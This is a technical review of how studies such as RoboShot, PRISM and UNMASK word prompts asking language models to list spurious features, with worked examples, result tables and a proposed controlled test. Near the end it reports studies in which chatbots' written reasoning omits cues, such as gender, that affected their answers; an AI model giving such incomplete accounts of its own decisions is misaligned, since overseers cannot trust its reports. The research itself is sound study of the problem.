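| Source | Language model | Wording | What the researchers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboShot | ChatGPT | "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]." | Spurious features that separate the classes |
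| RoboShot | ChatGPT | "List the true visual differences between [classes]." | Core features that separate the classes |
| RoboShot | LLaMA | "List the biased/spurious characteristics of [class]" | Spurious features of one class |
| RoboShot | LLaMA | "List the visual characteristics of [class]" | Core features of one class |
| RoboShot | GPT-2, Flan-T5 | "[class] typically" and "[class] usually" | Spurious features of one class |
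| RoboShot | GPT-2, Flan-T5 | Six openings, such as "[class] are" | Core features of one class |
| PRISM, first request | GPT-4o and others | Bias attributes "associated with the following zero-shot classification using CLIP" | Spurious features for a named classifier |
| PRISM, second request | GPT-4o and others | "Example of Panda and Camel with spurious connection with Desert and Bamboo" | Scene descriptions that follow this example |
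| UNMASK | GPT-4o | "Identify spurious patterns that appear consistently across these examples" | Patterns in a batch of unlabelled examples |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3 | "List the things most commonly seen around a [class]" | The surroundings of one class |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | GPT-3 | "List the most important features for recognizing something as a [class]" | Core features of one class |
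| *Escaping the SpuriVerse* | Chatbots that accept images | "Describe the potential spurious features" | Spurious features of one image |

For their Amazon task, Adila and colleagues asked a language model, "what are the biased differences between good and bad amazon reviews?" In ordinary English, a biased review is an unfair one, so a model could reasonably list the signs of an unfair reviewer instead of spurious features. That may be one reason why RoboShot gained less than half a point in worst-group accuracy on this task.

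### Sentence openings

GPT-2 only continues text, because OpenAI never trained it to follow instructions. Adila and colleagues therefore gave it sentence openings to complete. They used the same openings for Flan-T5, a Google model that can follow instructions.

RoboShot labels a feature spurious or core solely by which prompt opening produced it, but the openings for either list can produce both kinds. "Waterbirds typically", an opening for the spurious list, could naturally end with "live near lakes", which is spurious for the Waterbirds task, or "have webbed feet", which is core. Nothing in the opening favours one over the other. Openings for the core list, such as "[class] are" and "a [class] is", could end the same ways. Another core opening, "Stereotype of [class]", is an odd way to ask for core features.

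If the same feature is on both lists, it stays removed, because removal comes first and leaves nothing for boosting to double. In the earlier example with the landbird over water, removing the mostly-bird direction 0.1**w** + 0.9**b** left 0.659**w** − 0.073**b**. The inner product of that remainder with the same direction is 0.066 − 0.066 = 0, so boosting can't restore what was removed.

### Comparing classes or describing them one at a time

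A language model asked to describe only waterbirds will probably include feathers, wings and sky. These also apply to landbirds, so they can't explain why a classifier confuses the two. Asking how waterbirds differ from landbirds should keep shared features off the list. It also tends to produce the paired answers that RoboShot needs.

A model asked for contrasts between classes might miss a cue that has no counterpart in another class, such as a copyright tag that appears only on horse photographs. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of classes, so seven classes need only seven descriptions but form 21 pairs.

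When each class is described separately, someone has to decide which items to pair. For tasks with several classes, Adila and colleagues combined the items from each class in every possible way. This can match a core feature of one class with a spurious feature of another, such as "webbed feet" with "forest".

The effect is easy to calculate in the simplified space used earlier, where **w** stands for water and **b** for landbird. Suppose "webbed feet" has the embedding −**b** and "forest" has −**w**. Their difference is **w** − **b**, a mixture of scenery and bird. These are the scores for the right class before and after RoboShot removes that direction:

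| Image | Before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 0.7**w** + 0.3**b** | 0.5**w** + 0.5**b** | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.7**w** − 0.3**b** | 0.2**w** + 0.2**b** | 0.46 | −0.04 |

The classifier now labels the unusual image correctly but misclassifies the ordinary one. Both items were accurate descriptions, and the error came only from how they were paired.

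### Naming the classifier and giving an example

Molahasani and colleagues mention CLIP in their first request. This might help, because the language model's training data may include text about CLIP's known weaknesses. But researchers often illustrate those weaknesses with Waterbirds and CelebA. A model trained on their papers could name the background as a spurious feature in Waterbirds by repeating what they say, and would then do better on these benchmarks than on a new task. Any request for "spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds" raises the same concern, because its wording is close to that of the literature.

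The phrase "bias attributes" could itself shift the list toward gender, race or age, because "bias" often refers to these in discussions of AI. That would help with CelebA, where gender is the cue, but would be misleading for many other tasks.

PRISM's second request asks for scene descriptions with slots, along with separate lists of the classes and attributes that can fill them. The language model could therefore change the list of attributes here. The example it has to follow uses pandas, camels, bamboo and deserts.

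Both attributes in the example are natural surroundings, so a model that imitates it closely may list backgrounds more often than other kinds of cue. This suits Waterbirds very well but UrbanCars less well, since one of the two cues in UrbanCars is a separate object. Mertia and colleagues thought that cue impossible to guess, but the example may also have steered the language model away from it.

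The panda example can't be steering the model overwhelmingly toward backgrounds, because PRISM also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where the cue is not a background. Comparing PRISM-mini's attribute list with the attributes in PRISM's scene descriptions would show what the example changes, since PRISM-mini doesn't use those descriptions and the example should not affect it.

### Asking what surrounds an object

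Oikarinen and colleagues avoid words such as "biased". They ask for things "commonly seen around" a class, which is neutral wording but much more specific than "[class] typically". This wording separates most core features from surroundings without asking the model to judge what is spurious. Webbed feet, for example, are part of a waterbird and are not usually seen around one. Hosseini and colleagues used a similar idea in SpurLens, asking GPT-4 what else appears in pictures of an object.

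The researchers also gave GPT-3 two worked examples, which they say it needed to perform well. *CEIR* (2023), which uses the same two wordings with GPT-4, prints examples of this kind. The things listed around a tench, a freshwater fish, are a pond, fish, a net, a rod, a reel, a hook and bait. Those listed around a beer glass include beer, a bar, a coaster, a lime and a person.

These examples affect what the model lists as well as how it formats the list. Most of the tench items come from fishing, so they encourage the model to list things related to what people do with an object as well as where it is found. PRISM's example has no such items. But every item in these examples is a physical thing, so a model that follows them is unlikely to mention photographic style, image compression or the gender of the person in the picture.

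The request can also produce items that are hard to classify as spurious or not. Beer makes a beer glass easier to recognise, although it is not part of the glass. "Fish" is a broader name for a tench, so listing it as spurious would be a mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues did not need to separate surroundings from core features for their work. They combined the answers to both requests with those to a third, which asks for broader categories, and let the classifier use any of them. For CUB, a collection of bird species, they used only the request for important features, presumably because many species share the same surroundings. Anyone listing spurious features for Waterbirds would instead want the request for surroundings.

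Later work has kept these wordings. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes giving both to GPT-4, with separate lists for broad and narrow classes but not for core features and surroundings. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related classifier whose concepts for each dataset come from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model by then. It also gives an example of how mixing such concepts can lead to a mistake. The classifier labelled an image "barbershop" because it gave a high score to "a sign that says barbershop", although the image contained no such sign. Setting that score to zero corrected the mistake.

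### Definitions, categories and quotas

Ravuru and Srivastava leave less to interpretation. Their request to GPT-4o for UNMASK defines a spurious pattern as a superficial one that goes with the labels but that the task does not logically require. It then describes three categories:

- Lexical patterns depend on particular words or characters.
- Structural patterns depend on measurable properties, such as length or punctuation.
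- Relational patterns depend on a comparison between two pieces of text, such as the number of words they share.

GPT-4o must tag each proposal with a category. The later stages don't use the tags, but the researchers found in preliminary experiments that tagging made the proposals more varied. They give no figures, but the effect is plausible because four of UNMASK's ten final rules for MNLI concern word overlap or relative length, which a list of suspicious words would miss. The researchers left out the relational category for datasets with a single text per example.

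The request also requires each pattern to include exact words or thresholds and to occur in at least a few of the examples. The researchers withhold the labels and also forbid GPT-4o to mention how the two sentences are related.

Even with this much guidance, GPT-4o's list for film reviews included sentiment words, which are core features. A model may therefore misapply the term "spurious" even when the prompt defines it clearly.

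The researchers asked for at most five patterns per batch, and this limit probably had a large effect on the length of the list. The 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI make 125 batches of 40, so the limit allowed 625 proposals in total, which is exactly how many GPT-4o made. It seems to have treated the maximum as a target. The length of a list may therefore depend more on the request than on the number of problems in the data.

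### Four language models in RoboShot

Adila and colleagues compared lists from four language models, using the smaller CLIP model as the classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | No correction | ChatGPT | LLaMA | GPT-2 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9% | 54.4% | 36.5% | 39.9% | 32.4% |
| CelebA | 72.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| PACS | 82.1% | 86.3% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 80.3% |
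| VLCS | 20.5% | 33.0% | 18.2% | 26.1% | 20.5% |

On average, ChatGPT's lists raised RoboShot's worst-group accuracy by about 13 points, GPT-2's by three and LLaMA's by one, while Flan-T5's lowered it by half a point. Of the 12 results with the three weaker models, six are better than no correction, one is the same and five are worse. The RoboShot paper's conclusion that the method still outperforms the uncorrected classifier with weaker language models is therefore too generous.

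The comparison also can't show that ChatGPT knows more about spurious features, because it received a different request:

| | Classes compared | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| With "biased/spurious" | ChatGPT | LLaMA |
| Without | No model | GPT-2, Flan-T5 |

ChatGPT may have done best because it is more capable, because it was asked about differences, or both. Comparing LLaMA with GPT-2 raises the same problem, since the wording differed along with the model. Only GPT-2 and Flan-T5 received the same openings, and GPT-2, though older, did better on three of the four datasets, by six to eight points each time. The openings were unfinished sentences, which may suit a model that simply continues text, while Flan-T5 may work better with an instruction.

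Adila and colleagues suggest that the weaker models' answers still precisely separated useful terms from the rest. More likely, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 sometimes happened to mention the right surroundings, since their prompts didn't ask for that distinction.

The PACS results support this reading, since all three weaker models did worse on that dataset than no correction. The spurious cue in PACS is the style of the picture, but people who write about dogs or guitars rarely mention whether they are shown in a photograph or a sketch. Completions of "dogs typically" would mostly describe the dogs themselves, so the correction would remove core features.

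Differences in accuracy may also come from the length of the list. Adila and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost in proportion to the number of items RoboShot used, so a model that writes longer lists could produce higher accuracy without listing better cues.

The words used to represent a cue also matter. In another experiment on Waterbirds, the researchers already knew the cue was land or water and varied only how they represented it. Removing the direction given by the words "land" and "water" produced a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, barely above the 29.6% without correction. When they instead asked a language model for an exhaustive list of concepts related to each word and averaged the embeddings, worst-group accuracy rose to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

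The gap of almost 24 points comes from how the cue is worded, not from whether it is found, and it is nearly as large as the whole improvement that ChatGPT's lists achieved on Waterbirds. Two language models could identify the same cue and still get very different results because one wrote "land" and the other wrote "forests, fields and meadows".

### Five language models in PRISM

Molahasani and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which they changed the language model and kept the requests the same. These are the results on CelebA with the larger CLIP model:

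| Language model | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68.3% | 89.2% |
| o1 | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 86.9% |

The choice of model made a difference of 25 points, and two of the five models made the classifier perform worse than it did with no correction. The researchers say that a more capable language model can improve the results. The results in this table roughly fit that claim, but o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released after GPT-4o, did worse than both GPT-4o and its small version.

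Model size doesn't explain the order either. The paper lists Llama at 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini at about eight billion, yet GPT-4o mini did almost 23 points better. The figure for GPT-4o mini is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models. The Llama figure is doubtful too, because Meta never released a Llama 3.2 with 70 billion parameters.

The two models with the lowest worst-group accuracy had the highest average accuracy, and both averages were higher than the uncorrected classifier's. Their lists evidently changed CLIP's behaviour in a way that helped the common groups and hurt the rare one. A list that left out gender might do this, but the paper doesn't print the lists, so readers can't check.

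The comparison has three other weaknesses. The language model writes the scene descriptions as well as the list, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. PRISM-mini would have made a better test. Second, GPT-4o also produced the main results, so the researchers may have chosen settings that suited its descriptions. Finally, they averaged three runs with different starting points for training but don't mention asking for new lists. If each model wrote only one list, part of the 25-point range could be due to chance.

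RoboShot's list can also vary between runs, because ChatGPT can give a different answer each time someone asks. Adila and colleagues state that their main results involve no randomness, but this is true only of the calculations made once the list exists. Oikarinen and colleagues ran each request twice and combined the answers to account for this variation, though they don't report how much the two answers differed.

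### GPT-4o and an open-weight substitute in UNMASK

GPT-4o mini came close to GPT-4o in PRISM, but it was not good enough for UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava found in preliminary tests that it described patterns vaguely and often wrote code that was broken or didn't match the description, though they don't give numbers. The contrast makes sense because naming a few things that go with blond hair is much easier than finding a pattern in 40 sentence pairs and expressing it as a line of Python. A model that handles a class-name request well may not be good enough when the request includes examples and asks for code.

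The researchers also repeated the first half of UNMASK with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They used the same 5,000 sentence pairs and kept Qwen3-32B to check the code. The run took about half an hour and cost about $3.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 625 | 597 |
| Average precision of the final ten rules | 63% | 70% |
| Average coverage of the final ten rules | 21% | 18% |
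| Average odds ratio of the final ten rules | 4.83 | 6.86 |

Nine of GPT-4o's final ten rules also appeared among the proposals from gpt-oss-120b. When Qwen3-32B compared the two final lists, it rated eight of the ten rules as similar. Both lists included word overlap, negation in the second sentence and a difference in length. The gpt-oss-120b list lacked two of the rules that combine conditions on both sentences, which simple word statistics can't find.

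This is the best evidence that different models can produce similar lists when the request is carefully specified. Much of the agreement may come from the examples and the statistical tests, since both models saw the same data and the same filter chose which features to keep. The researchers did not repeat the reliance tests or the retraining with the new list, so we don't know whether it would correct a classifier equally well.

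Eight out of ten is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the rules a second run of GPT-4o would reproduce. The paper gives GPT-4o ten out of ten only because the rules came from that run. If a second run also reproduced eight, changing the model would have made no measurable difference, but if it reproduced all ten, the change would account for the two missing rules.

### Rewording a question with the same model

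Nobody seems to have published a controlled test comparing harmful and neutral wording in requests for lists of spurious features, with either older models or those of 2026. Liu and Yang's audit of clinical models used GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't compare ways of asking for a list. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reworded other kinds of questions.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) tested whether a prompt that looks like a test of gender bias changes the bias that a language model displays. Its design is a useful example to follow. The tasks were about physical attributes, such as "strong" or "bald", and the study separately varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an instruction. This gave four versions of each prompt where the task allowed it.

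Asking for "biased" differences may make the request clearer, or it may prompt a cautious answer that avoids sensitive features. For CelebA, that answer might leave out gender, the one item that matters.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) describes a test using images whose visual cues point to different answers. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B, a recent model that accepts images, to identify what each image showed. They used ten prompts, combining five neutral questions with two sets of answer instructions. The wording changed the strength of some preferences but never which cue the model preferred. Preferences were strongest when the question asked the model to "classify" the image.

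This result is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to know a model's main cue. But all the questions were neutral and didn't name the cues, so the result doesn't show what happens when a request contains a loaded word such as "spurious". Choosing between cues in an image is also different from recalling them.

Earlier studies, including one by Sclar and colleagues (2024), found that small changes to a prompt can significantly affect a language model's answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured how often a model still gives its most common answer after such changes. They wrote 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They asked a model each question 30 times in the same words, then once in each of 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a well-known butterfly for a birthday invitation.

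Their score for an answer is

π = DR × FR

where DR is the share of the 30 identical requests that produced the favourite answer, and FR is the share of the 30 reworded requests that produced that same answer. One model chose the monarch butterfly every time in the first case and 93% of the time in the second, which gives 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93. Asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of the identical requests but only 13% of the reworded ones. That score is about 0.09.

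Across four models, the model's most common answer, its favourite, came up more than 65% of the time on 53% of the questions. Only a quarter of these answers remained favourites after rewording, by the researchers' threshold of π > 0.40. Newer and larger models showed the same pattern. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, had strong favourites on 78% and 55% of the questions, and most of those were no longer favourites when the situation changed.

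A language model can repeatedly give the same answer to a question and still answer differently when someone rephrases it. Running a request twice, as Oikarinen and colleagues did, doesn't protect against this.

Lists of features may well be more stable than these answers, because a list can include several likely answers, while each question here called for a single arbitrary choice. Rewording the questions also changed the situation they described, and it may be sensible to choose different numbers for a raffle ticket and a classroom exercise.

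Vo and colleagues also compared one model with its earlier version, before the developers had trained it to follow instructions. Among strong favourites that nearly always survived rewording, 62% matched the earlier version's favourite, compared with 21% among those that almost never survived. If the same holds for lists, the items that keep appearing under different wordings are more likely to reflect the large body of text that the model first learned from. The case for class-name requests depends on the model drawing on that text.

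### A controlled test

A controlled test would use one language model and fill all four cells of the table for RoboShot:

| | Classes compared | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| With "spurious" | List ten spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds | List five spurious characteristics of waterbirds, then five of landbirds |
| Without | List ten differences between waterbirds and landbirds | List five characteristics of waterbirds, then five of landbirds |

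Each cell needs several paraphrases of the request, because the quirks of a single phrasing may affect the lists. Five paraphrases with six fresh answers each would give 30 lists per cell, or 120 for each model and task. All lists should be the same length, since longer lists can raise accuracy and change the overlap. Someone who doesn't know which request produced which list would then merge different names for the same feature, such as "water background" and "lakes".

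A simple measure of overlap between lists A and B is the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = number of items on both lists / number of items on either list

These invented lists have six items each to keep the example short:

| List | Request | Items |
|---|---|---|
| A | With "spurious" | Water, trees, sky, boats, flocks, webbed feet |
| B | With "spurious" | Water, trees, sky, boats, flocks, sand |
| C | Without | Water, trees, sky, reeds, fish, rocks |
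| D | Without | Water, trees, sky, reeds, fish, nests |

A and B contain seven different items between them and share five, an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. C and D also have an overlap of 0.71. Any list from the first pair shares only water, trees and sky with any list from the second, an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. In this example, adding "spurious" to the request changes the list much more than repeating the same request does.

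The 0.33 overlap between wordings means little without the 0.71 overlap between repeated answers to the same request. If repeated answers overlapped by only 0.35, almost all of the difference between wordings would be ordinary variation. Similarly, if two paraphrases of a request for spurious differences overlapped no more than a spurious and a neutral request do, the word "spurious" would have no special effect. The test should therefore report the average overlap separately for repeated answers to one sentence, for paraphrases within a cell, and for different cells.

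To check whether a difference between two cells could be due to chance, one can shuffle the paraphrases between the cells and recalculate the difference. The six answers to each paraphrase must stay together because they aren't independent. Ten paraphrases can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With only two paraphrases per cell, there are three possible splits, so the p-value could never be below 1/3, which is too high to be convincing.

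Vo and colleagues' formula could then identify the stable items. If "water" appears in 29 of 30 lists from one cell and 28 of 30 from another, its score is 0.97 × 0.93, or 0.90. If "boats" appears in 24 lists from the first cell and 3 from the second, its score is 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08, and its place on the list depends mostly on the wording.

People who don't know which wording produced each list should also mark every item as core or spurious, because overlap only measures how much the lists differ. Their marks would show whether the word "spurious" keeps core features such as webbed feet off the list. Repeating the procedure with a second model would separate the effect of the model from that of the wording, which RoboShot's comparison could not do. The tasks should include pairs of classes that appear in no well-known benchmark, because a model that has memorized the Waterbirds papers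 may answer "water" regardless of the wording.

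## Whether the list contains stereotypes or cues the classifier uses

"Biased" can describe a prejudiced person or a skewed sample, so the word makes a request to a language model ambiguous. If nearly all the waterbird photographs in a dataset show water, the dataset is biased only in the second sense.

One of RoboShot's text tasks was to tell whether a comment is about a woman or a man. For this task, Adila and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "the biased differences between comments about female and comments about male". If "biased" means prejudiced, a natural answer is that comments about women are more condescending, but if it means skewed, the answer might be that comments about men mention sport more often.

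Condescension and sport could both be useful items, since neither determines whom a comment is about. But a list of stereotypes would leave out dull cues such as comment length, while a list of cues the classifier uses would include the word "she", which appears much more often in comments about women and is also the best evidence for the correct label.

RoboShot's results can't show which meaning ChatGPT chose. The groups in this dataset are the two classes, so worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever sex the classifier recognises less well. It rose from 83.7% to 84.9% with BERT embeddings, but it doesn't separately measure accuracy on, for example, comments about women that mention sport.

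### Boosting a stereotype

A stereotype can also be listed as a core feature instead of a spurious one. GPT-2 and Flan-T5 produced RoboShot's core features by completing six sentence openings, one of which was "Stereotype of [class]". RoboShot boosts every feature on the core list, so a listed stereotype that the classifier already relies on would gain influence.

CelebA gives a simple example. Let **g** stand for "woman", with "man" as its opposite, and **h** for blond hair, with dark hair as its opposite. Suppose the sentence for the blond class has the embedding 0.4**g** + 0.6**h**, because captions mention blond women more often than blond men, and the sentence for dark hair is its opposite. A photograph of a blond man might be −0.4**g** + 0.3**h**. If the language model completes "Stereotype of a person with blond hair" with "is a woman", RoboShot doubles the gender component:

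| Treatment of the gender direction | Embedding of the blond man | "Blond" score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | −0.4**g** + 0.3**h** | 0.02 | Blond |
| Removed as spurious | 0.3**h** | 0.18 | Blond |
| Boosted as core | −0.8**g** + 0.3**h** | −0.14 | Dark |

The classifier barely classified this man correctly, and boosting makes it misclassify him. With real images, Flan-T5's lists lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but GPT-2's lists, made with the same openings, raised it slightly, so the opening evidently doesn't always do harm.

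### Four kinds of item

Whether an item is a stereotype and whether a classifier relies on it are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | The classifier relies on it | The classifier does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | Gender, for a classifier trained on CelebA to recognise blond hair | Low intelligence, for the same classifier |
| Not a stereotype | A copyright tag, for the classifier that recognised horses by it | Desert, for a classifier trained on Waterbirds |

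Many people associate blond hair with women, and the two are correlated in CelebA's photographs, so a classifier could use that association. It can't use the equally familiar stereotype that blondes are unintelligent, because a photograph of a face doesn't show intelligence. A classifier trained on Waterbirds can't rely on desert backgrounds either, because the dataset contains none.

A listed feature affects the classifier's accuracy only if the classifier uses it, whether or not the feature is a stereotype. Whether it is a stereotype matters for fairness and affects how seriously people take it. People will probably pay attention to an item about race whether or not the classifier relies on it, but they might think one about copyright tags is too silly to test.

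### What each mistake costs

A false alarm wastes a test and makes the other items harder to confirm. If researchers divide the 5% significance threshold evenly among the items, as Arcuschin and colleagues do, each item on a list of 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. Adding 60 stereotypes that the classifier doesn't use lowers that cutoff to about 0.0006, so researchers could miss a real but modest effect. False alarms about race or gender can also lead to unfounded accusations.

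A cue missing from the list can go unnoticed for a long time. CelebA's test set has 19,962 photographs, of which 180 show blond men. A classifier that misclassified all 180 would lose only 0.9 percentage points of average accuracy. If gender isn't on the list, people have little reason to check accuracy on blond men separately.

The third mistake is removing a core feature. If ChatGPT listed the use of "she" and "he" among the "biased differences", RoboShot would remove the direction between the two words, which is most of what the classifier needs.

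The worst mistake depends on how someone uses the list. If they use it only to decide what to test, the worst mistake is leaving out a cue, because a wrong item leads to only one unnecessary test, but a cue that isn't listed never gets tested. If they use it directly to make a correction, as RoboShot does, the worst mistake is removing a core feature.

### Stereotypes as first guesses

Stereotypes can be useful items on the list. A classifier may have learned from the same kind of material as the language model, and if web pages and captions keep repeating a belief, both may have picked it up. Someone looking for a classifier's weaknesses could reasonably test the popular beliefs first.

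Language models can supply stereotypes. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, GPT-3 and T0 to generate stereotypes about nationalities and about people from particular US and Indian states. They gave the models two known stereotypes at a time as examples and collected 80,977 different candidates. Giving more examples produced fewer new candidates.

They then asked people in eight regions to judge the 1,000 most distinctive candidates for each region. The raters said whether a belief was common in society, not whether they agreed with it. At least one rater recognised 7,750 of the candidates as stereotypes, but all three raters recognised only 1,171. Much of what a language model produces when asked for stereotypes is therefore either noise or a belief that only some people know.

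The answer also depends on where the raters live. Two of the three raters with South Asian identities living in North America recognised a stereotype of Nepalese people as mountaineers, but none of the three raters living in South Asia did. The same item can therefore be in the top row of the table of four cases for one person and the bottom row for another.

Jha and colleagues also point out that a strong association is not always a stereotype. Data may link women with both nursing and breast cancer, but only the link with nursing is a common stereotype. A classifier could rely on either, so a list of stereotypes would miss some cues about people, as well as cues like the copyright tag.

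The test of whether text classifiers had learned the stereotypes used sentence pairs like those in MNLI. One pair is "A seductive person bought a coat" and "An Italian person bought a coat". The correct label is always neutral, because the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The table shows how often three classifiers wrongly predicted that the first sentence implied the second, both for pairs based on stereotypes that raters had confirmed and for pairs that matched a nationality with an attribute at random.

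| Classifier | Random pairings | Confirmed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 36.0% | 42.7% |
| XLNet | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| ELECTRA | 3.5% | 21.5% |

Stereotypes misled XLNet about five times as often as random pairings did, and ELECTRA about six times as often. This is good evidence that a stereotype is a better guess than a random pairing. But both classifiers avoided the mistake on roughly four-fifths or more of the stereotype pairs, so each item still needs to be tested. The classifiers also date from 2018 to 2020. People had already removed the noise from the list, and an unchecked list would probably do worse.

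Stereotypes can also be cues in text that language models write. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then deleted the pronouns and every explicit mention of race or gender. A simple classifier could still identify the person's demographic group 96% of the time for GPT-4's descriptions and 92% for GPT-3.5's. A classifier trained on text like this could easily learn to rely on the stereotyped words that remain.

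A stereotype may also name the right feature but the wrong direction for its effect. Several of the hypotheses that Arcuschin and colleagues tested were that a model favours men. Testing six models across hiring, loans and university admissions, they found 22 significant gender effects that were not cited in the models' reasoning, all favouring women. All 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group.

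For some corrections the direction of the bias doesn't matter, since removing gender from an embedding removes it for men and women alike. But raising women's scores to compensate would widen the gap. The direction may also differ in other settings. The hiring test covered only software engineering, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the applications could have affected the result.

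QwQ-32B accepted applicants 4 percentage points more often when their application mentioned Spanish fluency, although the job description included no language requirement. This effect fits no familiar stereotype, so a list of only well-known prejudices would probably not have included it.

### Filtering a list for social importance

Some researchers select items for their social impact. In *Exploring Fairness across Fine-Grained Attributes in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) gave captions from Flickr30k, a general collection of photographs, to GPT-4o and asked it to infer attributes that might bias a model. GPT-4o produced 12,848 candidates and rated the social impact of each from 1 to 5. They discarded everything rated 3 or below, which left 3,857.

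A filter like this can change the makeup of a list. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates concern social categories such as race, and the other 80 concern scenery, objects and photographic style. If the filter keeps 18 of the first group and 12 of the second, it keeps 30% of the candidates, as the real one did. The share of social categories rises from 20% to 60%, even though the filtering doesn't depend on which features any classifier uses. The filter would almost certainly remove a copyright tag.

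This is sensible for a study of fairness but would be a mistake for a general list of spurious features. The size of the real effect is unknown, because Zhao and Yamasaki don't report how many items of each kind the filter removed. It did leave plenty besides race and gender. They sorted the survivors into five categories:

- demographic attributes, such as a scientist's gender
- culture and history, such as birthday traditions
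- geography and environment, such as the weather
- social roles and behaviour, such as smoking
- aesthetics and objects, such as building materials

They then chose 378 attributes by hand, with 70 to 90 from each category. For each attribute, an image generator made two sets of five pictures from descriptions that differed only in that attribute. Chatbots answered questions whose answers should not depend on the attribute. For example, they judged how environmentally conscious a house's residents were from pictures with modern or classic furnishings. GPT-4o then compared the answers for the two sets.

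The table shows how often the answers were consistent between the sets. Refusals counted as answers, so a chatbot that refused to answer about one group but not another would be inconsistent.

| Chatbot | Demographic attributes | Range across the other four categories |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.9% | 48.3–56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 39.6–47.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.5% | 42.9–49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.0% | 41.4–50.7% |
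| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.8% | 48.0–51.8% |

Every chatbot was most consistent on demographic attributes. Zhao and Yamasaki conclude that culture, surroundings and behaviour influence these models more than race and gender do. If so, a list that focuses on race and gender would miss the stronger cues.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because changing the weather or the furniture alters much more of a picture than changing a person's gender, which can leave most of it unchanged. The image generator also makes each picture from scratch, so other details may change too. The low scores are hard to interpret without a control that compares two sets of pictures made from the same description, to show how often the answers differ by chance.

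### Cues that models leave out

A language model might also fail to name a sensitive cue that it could identify. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 chatbots that accept images and write out their reasoning before answering. The chatbots classified the birds in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning included the background or the person's gender as a reason for the answer.

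On Waterbirds, the chatbots acknowledged using the background in 41% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. On CelebA, 11 of the 12 never acknowledged using gender, and the twelfth did so in 1% of cases. Many mentioned the person's gender, but not as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a background seems a reasonable clue to the type of bird, while gender does not seem a reasonable clue to hair colour.

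Gender probably decided few of the chatbots' answers on CelebA, so it would seldom appear even in a faithful account of their reasoning. Most of them were only 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate when gender matched the usual hair colour than when it didn't, and one was more accurate on the mismatched photographs. On Waterbirds, the gap ranged from 7 to 64 points.

That can't be the full explanation, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar gaps on the two datasets, 5 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds, but it acknowledged the background 70% of the time and never acknowledged gender.

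These results concern models' accounts of their own decisions. A model that lists cues for someone else's classifier doesn't have to explain its own behaviour, so the experiment only suggests that lists may omit sensitive cues. Arcuschin and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because the language model that proposed their items readily suggested gender, race and religion.

Models also differ in how often they mention such features. In the same study, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related item in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, versus 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a feature doesn't prove that a model relies on it, and on loan applications Grok's reasoning included explicit statements that demographic details were irrelevant.

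A model may also list only the inoffensive parts of a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues used published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans to compare model-generated descriptions with ones that people had written for the same prompts. The generated descriptions contained more words from the lists, but only inoffensive ones such as "tall" and "athletic". They never included words such as "criminal", "dangerous" and "lazy", while people used a wider range of the listed words. A candidate list with the same gap could miss a classifier's association between a group and crime, which is one of the most important to find.

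An outright refusal is at least easy to notice. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 hostile requests and made 41 versions of each, naming a different group in each version. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Llama 3.1 model. In one example, a model refused to give stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French.

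This pattern was fairly general. The three models together refused most often for Mexicans, transgender people and Jews, and least often for groups such as Americans, men and Taoists. Candidate lists could therefore be fullest for the groups that least need protection. But these prompts asked for abusive material, and refusals should be rarer for a much milder request to list spurious features.

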